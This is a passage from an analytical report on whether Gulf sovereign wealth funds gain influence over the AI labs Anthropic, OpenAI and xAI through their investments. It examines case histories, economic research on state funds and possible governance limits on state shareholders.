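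An investor's departure can also frighten other investors. If MGX had pulled out publicly and the remaining investors had insisted on a 1% lower price, Anthropic would have had to sell more shares to raise the same $30 billion. This would have cost its existing shareholders about $280 million, far more than the $10 million in the table. The same 1% cut would have cost OpenAI's shareholders about $1 billion. But MGX already owned shares in both companies and would have lost money too, so its threat to leave wouldn't have been very credible.

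Anthropic's listing reduced its need for any single investor. Zinner reports that the company expected to net about $117 billion from the listing and the accompanying private sale. Existing contracts require it to pay about $70.7 billion by the end of September 2027, which would leave about $46 billion of the new cash, before counting revenue or other costs. But its total commitments are roughly $900 billion over a much longer period. If revenue disappoints, Anthropic may have to look for large investors again.

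Even then, Anthropic's suppliers might have more leverage than the Gulf funds. Of the $26 billion that Anthropic raised in the private sale, $12.5 billion counted toward financing that Google and the chipmaker AMD had already promised. Google was still due to provide another $10 billion if certain conditions were met. Anthropic therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with Google, whereas a billion dollars from MGX would now make little difference.

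OpenAI is in a different position. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Sam Altman was seeking a further $50 billion and that Abu Dhabi was a possible source. If MGX had offered a tenth of that and nobody else would have replaced it, then under the formula OpenAI should have given up at most $1 billion.

This calculation shows where the hope of money would be enough to explain a large concession, but executives don't weigh favors this way. A chief executive may overvalue a loyal investor or refuse a profitable concession on principle. No public document shows a lab making a concession to a Gulf fund to secure a funding round.

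### Personal access to executives

Altman has regularly visited the UAE on fundraising trips since 2023, according to Albergotti. In September 2025 Abu Dhabi's AI university gave him its first honorary doctorate, and the following month MGX joined other investors in buying OpenAI shares from current and former employees. The doctorate shows that Abu Dhabi was courting him, but the share purchase is a poor example of money exchanged for a favor because it brought OpenAI no cash.

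An investor that meets a lab's chief executive several times a year can explain what its government wants before the lab's policy staff have formed a view. It can also learn about the lab's plans in these meetings, even if it has no information rights.

It is hard to tell whether an investor gets access because of its shares or for other reasons. Sheikh Tahnoon could meet a lab's chief executive as the UAE's national security adviser or as chairman of G42, even if MGX owned no stock. Altman also met the leaders of many countries on a world tour in 2023, before MGX existed, and most of those countries had no stake in OpenAI. Evidence of influence through access would have to show what a lab did after a meeting, such as dropping a planned restriction over the objections of its own policy staff. No such case is publicly known at any of the three labs.

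### Products adapted to a government's wishes

The best-documented case of possible accommodation is a version of ChatGPT for the UAE. In February 2026 Albergotti reported that OpenAI was working with G42 to adapt the chatbot to the local dialect, political outlook and limits on speech. OpenAI officials confirmed that the UAE government would use this version. The reported political adaptation rests on anonymous sources. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI and G42 were still working out the details, including possible content restrictions.

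OpenAI planned to keep offering its global version to the Emirati public. Where Emirati law prohibits content, it intended to restrict the answer and tell the user that it had done so.

OpenAI would adapt the model after its main training rather than build a new one. Developers can show a model examples of preferred answers and adjust it until it produces similar ones. They can use this method to teach it Emirati Arabic or to make it describe the government favorably. Users may find favorable descriptions much harder to notice than refusals. A user who is told that the law prevents an answer knows that something is missing, but may take a flattering account of the monarchy for the model's ordinary view.

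This case is consistent with special treatment for an investor's government, but a simpler explanation is that technology companies restrict content in order to operate in particular countries. Facebook, Google and Apple have long done this, including in countries that own no significant share of them. OpenAI's partnership with G42 also began a year before MGX first bought OpenAI shares. For evidence that the shareholding mattered, one would need to find that OpenAI had refused a comparable request from a government with similar laws and a similar budget but no shares.

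An older Abu Dhabi investment shows how a company can accommodate an investor with only a small stake. In 2009 Mubadala announced that it owned about 0.6% of General Electric and wanted to become one of its ten largest shareholders. The next year the two companies set up a finance venture in Abu Dhabi, each committing the same amount of capital. Press reports presented the venture as a way to develop the local financial sector and train citizens, and the rating agency Moody's later found its profitability modest. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) concludes that the venture appears to have been what General Electric gave in return for Mubadala's capital.

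Their conclusion is an inference from the venture's purpose and weak results. General Electric may instead have misjudged the business. But a 0.6% shareholder could hardly have forced the venture through with its votes, so if the interpretation is right, its influence came from the offer of money.

### Influence in Washington

A Gulf government can also change what a lab can do by influencing the officials who regulate it. OpenAI, for example, benefits when Washington allows chips into the Abu Dhabi campus, even if nobody in Abu Dhabi has pressured OpenAI. The two transactions that raise this concern both involve World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

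MGX agreed to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in March 2025. On May 1 a World Liberty co-founder announced that the payment would use the company's new stablecoin, USD1, according to Bloomberg's *Trump-Tied Stablecoin Used for MGX's $2 Billion Binance Deal* (2025). A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer takes in a dollar for each token, invests the dollars in safe assets and keeps the interest. At 4% interest, $2 billion of tokens would earn the issuer about $80 million a year until holders cashed them in.

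Fortune (2025) reported that the president's family and its partners stood to profit from the deal, but that it was too opaque for an exact figure. MGX could have paid in ordinary dollars, and its choice of USD1 immediately made the two-month-old stablecoin much larger. Democratic senators Warren and Merkley wrote to MGX and Binance and called the arrangement an unprecedented conflict of interest.

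The other transaction, the $500 million sale of 49% of World Liberty to Sheikh Tahnoon's representatives, stayed secret for a year. Eric Trump signed for the company four days before his father's presidential inauguration in January 2025. According to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump's Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026), $187 million of the $250 million first installment went to Trump family entities, and at least $31 million was due to entities linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy.

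Two executives from Tahnoon-backed companies joined World Liberty's board under the agreement, as Jaramillo reported in *UAE-linked firm bought major stake in Trump family crypto company*. The two people who signed for the buyer also held senior posts at G42, according to Weiss (2026) in *How a 'spy sheikh' bought 49% of the Trump family's flagship crypto*.

World Liberty confirmed the sale but said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had taken part and that any claim of a link to chip policy was "100% false." The White House said that Trump's children managed his assets in a trust, that there were no conflicts of interest, and that Witkoff had divested from the company. Trump told reporters "I don't know about it," according to Bloomberg's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026).

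World Liberty's spokesperson defended the sale as a private company raising capital. That description doesn't fit the first installment well, because at least 87% of it was for the families who already owned the company, leaving at most $32 million for the business. The price is hard to judge. Paying $500 million for 49% implies a value of just over $1 billion for a company that at launch had no product except a token it was selling. World Liberty says it has since become worth much more. If so, Tahnoon's side may have made a good investment, but a profitable purchase can still win goodwill for a government.

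In January, House Oversight Democrats' *Professionalized Corruption* (2026) argued that foreign interests were using the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures to buy favor. In October, a shareholder of Circle, a competing stablecoin company, sued Trump and World Liberty over more than $2 billion in deals linked to the UAE, as Henderson (2026) reported in *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*. The shareholder alleges that the payments violated the Constitution, which bars officials from accepting money from foreign states without Congress's consent. World Liberty responded that it follows all US laws. In November, a Democratic lawmaker again questioned the timing of the sale, and the company and the White House repeated their denials, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions Over UAE Royal-Backed* (2026).

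Saudi Arabia's experience weakens the theory that the UAE needed these payments to get chips. Humain received approval for as many chips as G42, although no Saudi state investor is known to have bought a stake in World Liberty. But the Saudi case can't show whether the payments increased or sped up Washington's much larger chip pledge to the UAE. Neither transaction gave MGX any new rights at a lab.

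### What research on sovereign wealth funds has found

Economists have studied thousands of purchases by state funds, mostly to learn whether politics affects where the funds invest and how the companies perform afterwards. They rarely observe a fund asking a company for anything, so they look for the effects of politics in prices, profits and the choice of companies.

*The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) examined 2,662 deals that 29 funds made from 1984 to 2007. Funds with politicians in their management made 45% of their investments at home, compared with 31% for the others. Funds that relied on outside managers made 8% at home. The politically managed funds also tended to buy in industries where share prices were high relative to earnings, and those prices then fell. The study can't show that politicians caused these differences, since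 countries that let politicians manage a fund may differ in other ways.

These results are relevant to MGX, whose board consists of officials and executives of state-linked companies. But the average purchase in the sample was 57% of a company, and the data leave out small stakes bought on the open market. The study is therefore better evidence of whether politics affects a fund's choices than of whether a shareholder with 2% can influence a company.

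Bortolotti and colleagues compared 1,018 purchases of listed shares by state funds from 1980 to 2012 with 5,975 purchases by private financial investors. For each, they measured how much more the company's share price rose around the announcement than the wider market would predict. The average was 0.84% for state funds and 4.82% for private investors. Most of the gap arose because the two groups bought different kinds of companies and stakes. The researchers call the remaining 1.31 percentage points the sovereign wealth fund discount.

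The paper considers three explanations. State funds might supervise managers better than other investors because they can wait longer for returns, but then share prices should have risen more. The funds might impose political aims on companies. Or they might stay so passive, to avoid a backlash, that bad managers keep their jobs. The discount fits either of the last two explanations. It was larger when funds under close political control bought bigger stakes, and when a fund combined a bigger stake with a board seat, so the paper favors the political explanation.

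State funds nevertheless took board seats in only 6.7% of their foreign purchases, compared with 29.5% for private investors. Mubadala took none in the 16 purchases the study recorded, even though its average stake was 34%. The Qatar Investment Authority took seats in about 10% of its 66. The absence of Gulf directors at the labs is therefore normal for these funds and only weak evidence of special restraint.

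When investors bought stakes below 5%, share prices fell 0.55% if the buyer was a state fund and rose 0.60% if it was a private investor. Every known Gulf stake in a lab is below 5%. Traders apparently saw a difference even when the fund had little voting power, but price changes reflect only their expectations, which may have been wrong. The sample also contains only listed companies. The authors suspect that political pressure is stronger in unlisted ones, and the labs were unlisted when they received most of the Gulf money.

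Economists disagree about how active the funds are. Kotter and Lel, whose work Bortolotti and colleagues dispute, found that share prices react to state funds much as they do to other institutional investors. *Taming Leviathan*, a later paper by Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss, found a larger discount for domestic purchases and for funds from non-democratic countries.

Political relations also seem to affect where funds invest. *Bilateral political relations and sovereign wealth fund investment* (Knill, Lee and Mauck, 2012) modeled the decision to invest in a country separately from the amount invested. It found that funds preferred countries with which their own governments had weaker relations, and that politics mattered less for the amount. *Determinants of Sovereign Wealth Fund Investment in Private Equity*, which covers 50 funds and 903 companies from 1984 to 2009, found that weak relations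 also made funds more likely to buy into unlisted companies. Governments may be using investment to build relationships they lack, although Abu Dhabi's purchases in the United States, a long-standing security partner, don't fit that pattern neatly.

*Sovereign wealth fund investments and the US political process* (Calluzzo, Dong and Godsell, 2017) is the study closest to the worry about Washington. It matched American companies' campaign contributions with purchases by state funds from eight countries, including Qatar, Kuwait and the UAE, from 2005 to 2014, according to Newswise. After the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision let companies spend much more freely on elections, the probability that a politically active company would receive investment from a state fund rose by 23 percentage points, according to an account of the findings published by Canada's Smith School of Business.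 Companies' contributions also increased almost threefold after a state fund invested, relative to a control group.

US law bars foreign governments from contributing to American campaigns, so a politically active company could be a useful way around the ban. The results don't prove that any fund asked a company to give more, because a company with a new foreign shareholder might do so on its own to protect itself from regulators. Still, the pattern is a reason to look at a lab's political spending as well as its products.

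None of these studies measured whether a company became quieter about human rights or changed its position on export controls. Their evidence makes boardroom intervention by a small Gulf shareholder look unlikely, but it is much less informative about self-censorship.

### SoftBank and the killing of Jamal Khashoggi

In October 2018 Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the kingdom's consulate in Istanbul. Companies that had taken Saudi money came under pressure to respond, and none had taken more than SoftBank. PIF and Mubadala had committed about $60 billion to its first Vision Fund, a technology fund that Hancock puts at $93 billion. Days after Khashoggi disappeared, Bloomberg published an interview in which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said PIF would put another $45 billion into a second fund.

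SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, canceled a speech at an investment conference in Riyadh that month but still met the crown prince. In November he condemned the killing and said that SoftBank had a responsibility to the Saudi people to keep managing their money. He may have been cautious because he hoped for another $45 billion from PIF, but also because he had to manage the $45 billion it had already committed. A fund manager can't simply hand back money it has invested in dozens of companies. The Saudi money for the second fund never came, and SoftBank mostly financed that fund itself.

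The two Gulf funds affected one of SoftBank's business decisions. SoftBank had planned to spend about $16 billion to take control of WeWork. According to press reports at the time, PIF and Mubadala objected, and in January 2019 SoftBank invested $2 billion instead. A falling stock market also made the larger deal harder to finance. Investors that supply nearly two-thirds of a fund can expect its manager to listen, but MGX has never supplied anything close to that share of a lab's money.

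Other executives distanced themselves from Saudi Arabia more clearly. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, withdrew from the Riyadh conference although PIF's managing director sat on his board. The heads of JPMorgan and Ford also withdrew. The entertainment company Endeavor returned a $400 million PIF investment in 2019. Altman was then advising on Neom, the crown prince's planned city on the Red Sea, and suspended that role until the facts were known.

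So having a Saudi shareholder didn't stop Uber's chief executive from publicly skipping the conference, and executives at companies without one behaved similarly. But skipping a conference takes little sacrifice. Endeavor was unusual in giving up money, and many financiers returned to the conference the following year. Outrage over a killing may prompt a company to speak out without much effect on its investment decisions.

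### Saudi agents inside Twitter

Saudi Arabia obtained private information about Twitter's users in 2014 and 2015, and the documented method was bribery. Prince Alwaleed and his company, Kingdom Holding, owned a stake in Twitter at the time that reached about 5%, but the case doesn't show that the stake gave Saudi Arabia access to the data.

In 2019, prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees whom an aide to Mohammed bin Salman had cultivated. Ahmad Abouammo, who had managed relationships with media figures in the Middle East, received a luxury watch and at least $300,000. In 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other crimes. Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, had looked up the data of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. He left for Saudi Arabia before prosecutors could arrest him.

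The criminal case didn't depend on share ownership. The two men had access through their jobs, and the Saudi official could have approached them even if no Saudi had owned Twitter shares. PIF didn't buy into Kingdom Holding until 2022. The Saudi authorities detained Alwaleed in 2017, which makes him an unlikely partner in an operation run from the crown prince's office.

The shares could still have affected how Twitter responded. In late 2015 the company warned some users that state-sponsored actors might have targeted them, but it didn't name Saudi Arabia. About six months later its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, met Mohammed bin Salman in New York. Critics see this as deference, but the shareholding is only one possible reason for Twitter's conduct, and no published evidence points to it in particular. Twitter also had a large Saudi audience to protect and an investigation under way.

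The case means that refusing Gulf investors would not keep Gulf intelligence services out of the AI labs. A chatbot company stores conversations that a government tracking dissidents would value, and that government could get them more directly through an employee who can read them than through the staff who handle investor relations.

### Whether the labs changed their positions

If Gulf money had bought a lab's support or silence, the lab's public positions might have changed after the investment. The known record shows no clear reversal.

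| Lab | Before its first Gulf state investment | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lobbied against large Gulf data centers and for strict chip controls | Still argues for strict controls on China; no known public campaign against Gulf chip sales |
| OpenAI | Already had a partnership with G42 | Expanded its Gulf partnerships |
| xAI | No detailed public policy on Gulf exports | No detailed public policy, but a planned data center with Humain |

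OpenAI's record suggests continuity, since it was working with Abu Dhabi before MGX existed. xAI had no stated position to change.

Anthropic is the harder case because it had opposed something its new investors' governments wanted. Its campaign against Gulf data centers seems to have faded, and it isn't known to have objected publicly when Washington approved chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025. But the campaign had already failed by July, before Qatar invested. The administration had also said it would withdraw the export rule Anthropic had wanted to strengthen, so by November there was much less left to campaign for.

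On surveillance, Anthropic refused the Defense Department's demands and disclosed the misuse of Claude in the UAE, both after taking Gulf money. Each is evidence against the idea that its investors had silenced it, though refusing the Pentagon did not harm Abu Dhabi. None of the three labs is known to have campaigned on human rights in the Gulf before taking the money, so their silence since then isn't a change.

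Even if Anthropic had clearly softened a position the week after a Gulf fund invested, the timing wouldn't show that the money caused the change. Anthropic might have softened its position privately beforehand, making the investment possible. Investors may also choose labs that already agree with them. Or a third event may have caused both. For instance, the administration's embrace of the UAE in May 2025 made opposition to Gulf data centers less useful and Gulf investment more acceptable.

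Coincidences in timing are also more likely than they seem. Gulf investors bought Anthropic shares in September 2025 and in February, May and November 2026. Every day from the first purchase to the last fell within three months before or after a purchase, so any statement Anthropic made in those 14 months would look suspiciously timed to someone searching for a connection. Within a week of announcing Qatar's investment in September 2025, for example, Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control from using Claude, but nobody suggests that Qatar asked for the ban.

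The case for influence would be more convincing if a lab had made a change that served its investor's particular interests and labs without Gulf money had not. These three labs can't be compared that way because all of them took Gulf money. Internal messages would be better evidence, and Amodei's leaked memo is the only detailed example. In it, he anticipates the influence of future investors but doesn't describe giving in to it.

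Anthropic's listing allows a partial test, because the company now depends less on Gulf capital than it did in 2025. If the hope of Gulf investment kept it quiet about Gulf data centers, it should be more willing to criticize them in 2027. Continued silence would be only weak evidence against that explanation, because Anthropic would still have reasons to avoid a quarrel with an administration that supports the data centers.

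## Setting limits and checking that they hold

Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff in 2025 that the company would resist investors' demands for anything beyond shares, but he described no rule that would require it to. Labs, governments and the funds themselves could adopt several such rules. Most would restrict what an investor may own, see or vote on, and few would address the harder problem of restricting what a lab may do for an investor whose money it hopes to get.

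### Nine limits and their weaknesses

| Limit | What it blocks | Main cost | How it fails | Known use at the labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Influence through shareholder votes | Possibly a lower share price | The investor offers money or contracts instead | Anthropic's Class N, mainly for business partners |
| Cap on one state's combined holding | Gradual accumulation through several funds | The lab turns money away | The state buys through companies that don't bear its name | None known |
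| No board seat or observer | Access to board papers and discussions | Very little | Executives meet the investor privately | All three labs in practice, without a published rule |
| Information limited to financial accounts | Access to research, models and security plans | The investor may pay less | Accounts still reveal spending on compute, and people talk | Terms not public |
| Ban on tying shares to data-center or product deals | Open exchanges of money for a favor | The lab loses some useful combined deals | The parties sign two separate contracts | None known |
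| Recusal of executives with personal ties | Favors to friends and business partners | Key people leave the negotiations | Nobody discloses the tie | None known over a Gulf tie |
| Publication of investors' terms | Secret rights and side agreements | Rivals and other investors see the terms | The promise is never written down | Partial, through Anthropic's and SpaceX's filings |
| Enforcement of usage policies against an investor's government | Special treatment for a customer | Lost sales, and perhaps a lost data center | The government uses an intermediary's account | Anthropic has disclosed misuse in the UAE |
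| Right to buy the shares back | A lasting tie to an investor that breaks its terms | A great deal of cash | The lab can't afford to use it | None known |

A lab gives up little by selling non-voting shares, because investors in technology companies are used to unequal votes. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. A lab also gives up little by keeping an investor off the board, and doing so usually avoids a CFIUS review. But both limits guard against an investor that uses formal power, and there is no public record of a Gulf fund trying to do so at a lab.

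A cap works only if it adds up the stakes held by all of a government's funds. Otherwise Abu Dhabi could hold 2% of a lab through each of MGX, Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and stay below a 3% limit. The lab must also decide whether to count outside investors' money in MGX's fund. It should count everything MGX controls if the cap is meant to limit votes, but only the state's own portion if the cap is meant to limit how much a government profits.

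Anthropic would have to word a ban on tied deals carefully, because it already has a tied deal with a supplier. Zinner reports that the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached milestones. The arrangement is public and has an obvious business purpose. A ban could cover only investors that a foreign state controls, or it could allow tied deals that the lab publishes in full.

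Recusal is hardest to apply to chief executives, the people who matter most. A rule could cover a director whose firm invests alongside MGX. But if it also covered regular personal contact, it would remove chief executives from fundraising, a large part of their job.

A lab that doesn't want to publish every contract could instead publicly declare that no state investor has any right beyond those attached to its shares. Investors could sue a listed company if the declaration were false, so it would have some credibility, though it wouldn't cover an unwritten understanding.

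Usage policies, by contrast, restrict a government as a customer, whether or not it owns shares in the lab. A lab could publish how many government accounts it investigates and closes in each country, and outsiders could then compare the UAE with similar countries that own no shares. The figures would not include a ministry that used the model through a contractor or a local cloud company.

A lab's right to buy back an investor's shares is useful mainly as a threat. Buying out MGX's estimated stake in Anthropic just after the listing would have cost about $24 billion and let the fund keep its profit. A right to repurchase at the original price would be a stronger deterrent, but few investors would accept it. The lab would have to include a buyback right when it sold the shares, since Delaware law generally doesn't let a company add a transfer restriction to existing shares without the holder's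 agreement.

### Suspending a state's votes

The best-known proposal for limiting state shareholders dates from an earlier wave of Gulf investment. In 2007 and early 2008, state funds put billions of dollars into American banks, and an Abu Dhabi entity bought 8.1% of AMD. In response, *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Corporate Governance* (2008), by the law professors Gilson and Milhaupt, proposed a rule for all foreign governments. A share in an American company would lose its vote when a state-controlled investor bought it and regain the vote when the investor sold the share to a private buyer.

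Gilson and Milhaupt start from the premise that most investors in a public company gain from it only through the share price, so they all want that price to rise. This agreement breaks down when a shareholder can also gain in another way. For example, a shareholder who owns a tavern across the street from one of the company's factories may oppose closing the factory even when closing it is best for the company.

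If a state shareholder persuades a company to transfer technology to a firm in its own country, the state gets the whole benefit, while all the shareholders bear the loss.

Gilson and Milhaupt think more disclosure wouldn't solve this. A fund can truthfully report that it has always invested for profit, but its government can change its instructions at any time. Since nobody can reliably tell which funds have political aims, the rule has to apply to all of them.

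Taking the votes away permanently would penalize funds that want only returns. Suppose a voting share sells for $100 and an otherwise identical non-voting share for $95. A fund that paid $100 but could pass on only a non-voting share would lose $5. If the vote returns on sale, the fund buys and sells at the same price and gives up only the use of the vote in between, which matters only to a fund that wants influence. Such a fund has a reason to stay away, and no official has to judge anyone's motives. Gilson and Milhaupt also offer a variant in which the state's shares are automatically voted in the same proportions as everyone else's.

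Anthropic's Class N shares also generally gain a vote when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, but the charter attaches the voting restriction to the share itself rather than to the owner, as in the 2008 proposal.

| | Gilson and Milhaupt's proposal | Anthropic's Class N |
|---|---|---|
| Who has no vote | Any foreign state investor | Any holder of the class, state or private |
| Shares a state fund buys on the stock market | Lose their votes | Keep their votes, because they are Class A |
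| When the votes return | On sale to a buyer no state controls | On sale to any unaffiliated buyer, including another state |
| Who makes the rule | Government | The company |

Class N would therefore restrain a Gulf fund only if Anthropic sold it those shares and the fund, unlike MGX, never bought Class A.

The chief objection to removing a state investor's votes is that votes were never its main channel of influence. Rose, in *Sovereign Investing and Corporate Governance* (2013), found that sovereign wealth funds were "almost entirely disengaged" from the governance of American companies, with Norway's fund as the exception. Gilson and Milhaupt admit that a company hoping for more money may try to please a fund that has no votes, and that a government can bargain through its state-owned operating companies. Abu Dhabi could do this through G42, and Saudi Arabia through Humain.

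They still expected the gap to be small, for two reasons that apply poorly to the labs. The first was that informal pressure depends on votes, because executives listen to a shareholder who could help replace them. Anthropic's founders can win the general vote without anyone's help, so MGX's estimated 1.4% of that vote gives executives little reason to listen to it, and suspending MGX's votes would change little. The second was that public companies must disclose large share sales and important contracts. The labs were private when they took most of their Gulf money, and OpenAI still is.

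The proposal would be more useful as insurance in case Anthropic's founders lost their special share. Outside votes would then count for about twice as much, and a state that had kept buying shares on the market might own far more than 2%. But Gilson and Milhaupt expected other countries to retaliate by suspending the votes of American public investors such as CalPERS, California's pension fund for public employees, which has used its votes to press foreign companies for better governance.

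### The Santiago Principles and transparency scores

The funds responded to the worries of 2008 with the Santiago Principles, a voluntary code of 24 practices covering their legal basis, governance and how they invest. Under Principle 21, ownership rights are part of an investment's value, and a fund that uses them should protect that value and disclose its general approach to voting. The code doesn't rule out political investing. Rose reads one provision as arguably allowing some strategic behavior if the fund discloses the policy.

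Enforcement of the code is weak. Members of the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF), which promotes it, assess themselves every three years, and nobody audits or scores the results, according to Global SWF's *2025 GSR Scoreboard* (2025). The forum's members held 75% of all sovereign wealth fund assets in 2008 but about half by 2025. The Qatari and Omani funds take part, and both appeared in the member news IFSWF published in May (2026).

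Global SWF, a data firm, runs its own annual assessment of 200 state-owned investors. It asks 25 yes-or-no questions about each and uses only public information.

| Investor | Score in 2025 | Known connection to the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Public Investment Fund (Saudi Arabia) | 100% | Backs Humain and owns 16.9% of Kingdom Holding |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | 92% | Bought FTX's Anthropic shares and is a partner in MGX |
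| Oman Investment Authority | 92% | Invested in xAI |
| Qatar Investment Authority | 68% | Invested in Anthropic and xAI |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | 56% | None known, but has the same chairman as MGX |
| MGX and Humain | Not rated | MGX invested in all three labs, Humain in xAI |

PIF's perfect score is a reason not to read too much into these figures. The fund scored 28% in 2020, according to Arab News' *PIF earns perfect score on Global SWF Index* (2025), and reached 100% after it began to publish annual updates on environmental and social issues. Only four of the 25 questions concern transparency about investments: strategy, holdings, total assets and returns. A commitment to net-zero emissions earns as much credit as disclosing any one of these. No question covers whether a government instructs the fund, how the fund votes or what side agreements it has with companies.

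State investors in the Middle East and North Africa do badly on basic financial disclosure. Of the 31 that Global SWF covered, 14 didn't disclose total assets and 25 didn't report returns. Mubadala stopped publishing its one-year return in 2024. Global SWF acknowledges a possible conflict of interest because 45 of the 200 investors it rates are or have been its customers, though it takes no payment for the ratings.

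Global SWF (2026) gave perfect scores to nine funds in July 2026, none of them from the Gulf, and Middle Eastern investors averaged below 50%. PIF had therefore lost its perfect score, though it may not have become more secretive, because Global SWF had changed three of the questions, including one on the use of AI. The ratings also leave out MGX, the most frequent Gulf buyer of lab shares, which is a more serious gap for someone judging an investment in a lab.

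### A $5 billion request

Suppose a Gulf fund owns 2% of Anthropic and offers to buy $5 billion of new shares if the company opens a training site in the fund's country. At the listing price of $83, the fund would get about 60 million shares and raise its stake to 2.4%.

| Limit | Would it stop the request? |
|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | No, because the fund is offering money and not using votes |
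| Cap on the state's combined holding | It could stop the share purchase if the state's total would exceed the cap, but not the site |
| No board seat or observer | No |
| Information limited to accounts | No, though the fund would know less about the lab's alternatives |
| Ban on tied deals | Yes, as long as the fund states the condition |
| Recusal | Only if the people who favor the site have ties to the fund |
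| Publication of terms | No, but outsiders would learn of the condition |
| Usage policies | No, though they would apply if the government later misused the lab's models |
| Right to buy shares back | No |

The ban on tied deals is the only limit that directly addresses the request, and it is easy to avoid. The fund could buy its shares in March without conditions, and in June a state-owned developer could offer Anthropic a cheap lease. No contract would connect the two deals, but everyone involved would know that the fund might invest again.

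A rule about the site itself would be harder to evade. Anthropic could publicly rule out training its most capable models in certain countries, or require the directors elected by its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any site in a shareholder government's territory. Either rule would apply even if no one had linked the lease to the shares. The drawback is that Anthropic might have to turn down a good site that had nothing to do with the investor.

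The US government could also stop the project by refusing to license the chips, and it can restrict the models too. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and that the company took them offline. A similar order could make a training site with local engineers unworkable, whoever owned the lab's shares.

Anthropic wouldn't need the $5 billion. Mowshowitz put its cash on hand at $131 billion even before the listing, so the offer would add less than 4%. If Anthropic agreed anyway, it would more likely be for cheap electricity or quick construction than for the money. OpenAI might find the same offer harder to refuse. Under the assumptions used above for its March 2026 round, the offer would justify a concession of up to $500 million.

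To find out whether the money had influenced the choice of site, an outsider would need to see:

- the lab's ranking of possible sites before the offer, and its reasons for any later change
- the fund's written offer, with drafts and side letters
- a record of meetings between the lab's executives, the fund and the state's data-center companies
- the board minutes, including who took part and who stepped aside
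- the lease, and the ownership of the company offering it

The site rankings would be the most useful. If the Gulf site had always been the lab's first choice, the offer probably made little difference. If it rose from fourth to first while its costs stayed the same, the lab would need to explain why. These records aren't normally public, though a court or a congressional committee could demand them.

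### What a stock market listing changes

Before its listing, Anthropic could choose its owners. Forge, a broker of private shares, told customers that Anthropic had cautioned against any transfer without its approval. RealClearMarkets' *With Anthropic, Do Investors Own What They Think They Own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic cracked down on unapproved resales in May 2026, which alarmed people who thought they owned part of the company.

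Anthropic no longer has that control over ordinary trading. If PIF wanted 1% of Anthropic, it could buy about 135 million shares on the Nasdaq for roughly $12 billion, a little over 1% of PIF's assets. It would not need Anthropic's consent or, for a passive purchase, a CFIUS review. The stake would be too small to require prompt public notice, so Anthropic's managers might learn of it from PIF's next quarterly report.

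A listed company can still limit what a state investor may do. US law restricts foreigners to 25% of an airline's votes, and American airlines' charters suspend foreign votes above that limit. A lab could write a similar rule for state investors. OpenAI is best placed to do this, because it can still choose its buyers and will probably rewrite its charter before it lists.

Anthropic lost control over who buys its shares but gained a much larger pool of investors. Gulf funds invested a record $53.9 billion worldwide in the first half of 2026, Global SWF reported. Anthropic raised more than twice that amount in a few days. A company that can do this has less reason to accept a fund's conditions, at least while its shares are popular.

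A listing also brings more disclosure, but companies of Anthropic's size can do large deals without revealing much. US rules require a prompt report of a private share sale only if it reaches 1% of the outstanding shares of that class. The 60 million shares in the example would be about 0.6% of Class A, so Anthropic could wait to disclose the sale until its next regular report, which might describe the buyer only by category. If the shares were Class N, a smaller class, the same number would exceed 1%, and Anthropic would have to report the sale within four business days. The lease would become public only if it was important enough to count as a material contract, which is a hard standard to meet for a company with about $900 billion in commitments.

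A stock exchange listing also doesn't guarantee an independent board. Anthropic's filing describes it as a "controlled company", a status that exempts it from some Nasdaq rules on independent directors. Anthropic's trust provides a separate check, but Nasdaq doesn't require the company to have such a trust.

### Proposals and replies

Some proposals go further than suspending votes. Gilson and Milhaupt cite two economists, Joshua Aizenman and Reuven Glick, who encouraged state funds to invest only through index products, which hold many companies in fixed proportions. This would directly address labs' hope of future money, because an index investor can't offer a lab $5 billion or threaten to withhold it. It would also shut Gulf funds out of private funding rounds, where the labs needed their money and MGX made most of its gains.

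The most ambitious bill in Congress on the ownership of AI companies is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which doesn't restrict foreign funds. Sanders released its text in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The bill would require covered companies to transfer half of their equity to a federal fund, which would pay dividends to the public and receive votes and board seats. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

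If the transfer reduced every holding by the same proportion, a Gulf fund's 2% would become 1%. But the American government would be a lab's largest shareholder as well as its regulator, a conflict like the one critics see in Sheikh Tahnoon's several offices. Gulf governments could also cite the law whenever Washington objected to state ownership elsewhere.

Investors can object that limits on state shareholders are discriminatory, since they depend on who owns the shares and not on anything the owner has done. Such rules have a long history in the United States. *Grip of Nationalism* notes that the charters of the First and Second Bank of the United States denied votes to foreign investors. Gilson and Milhaupt answer the objection by saying that their version of the rule leaves the financial value of the shares intact.

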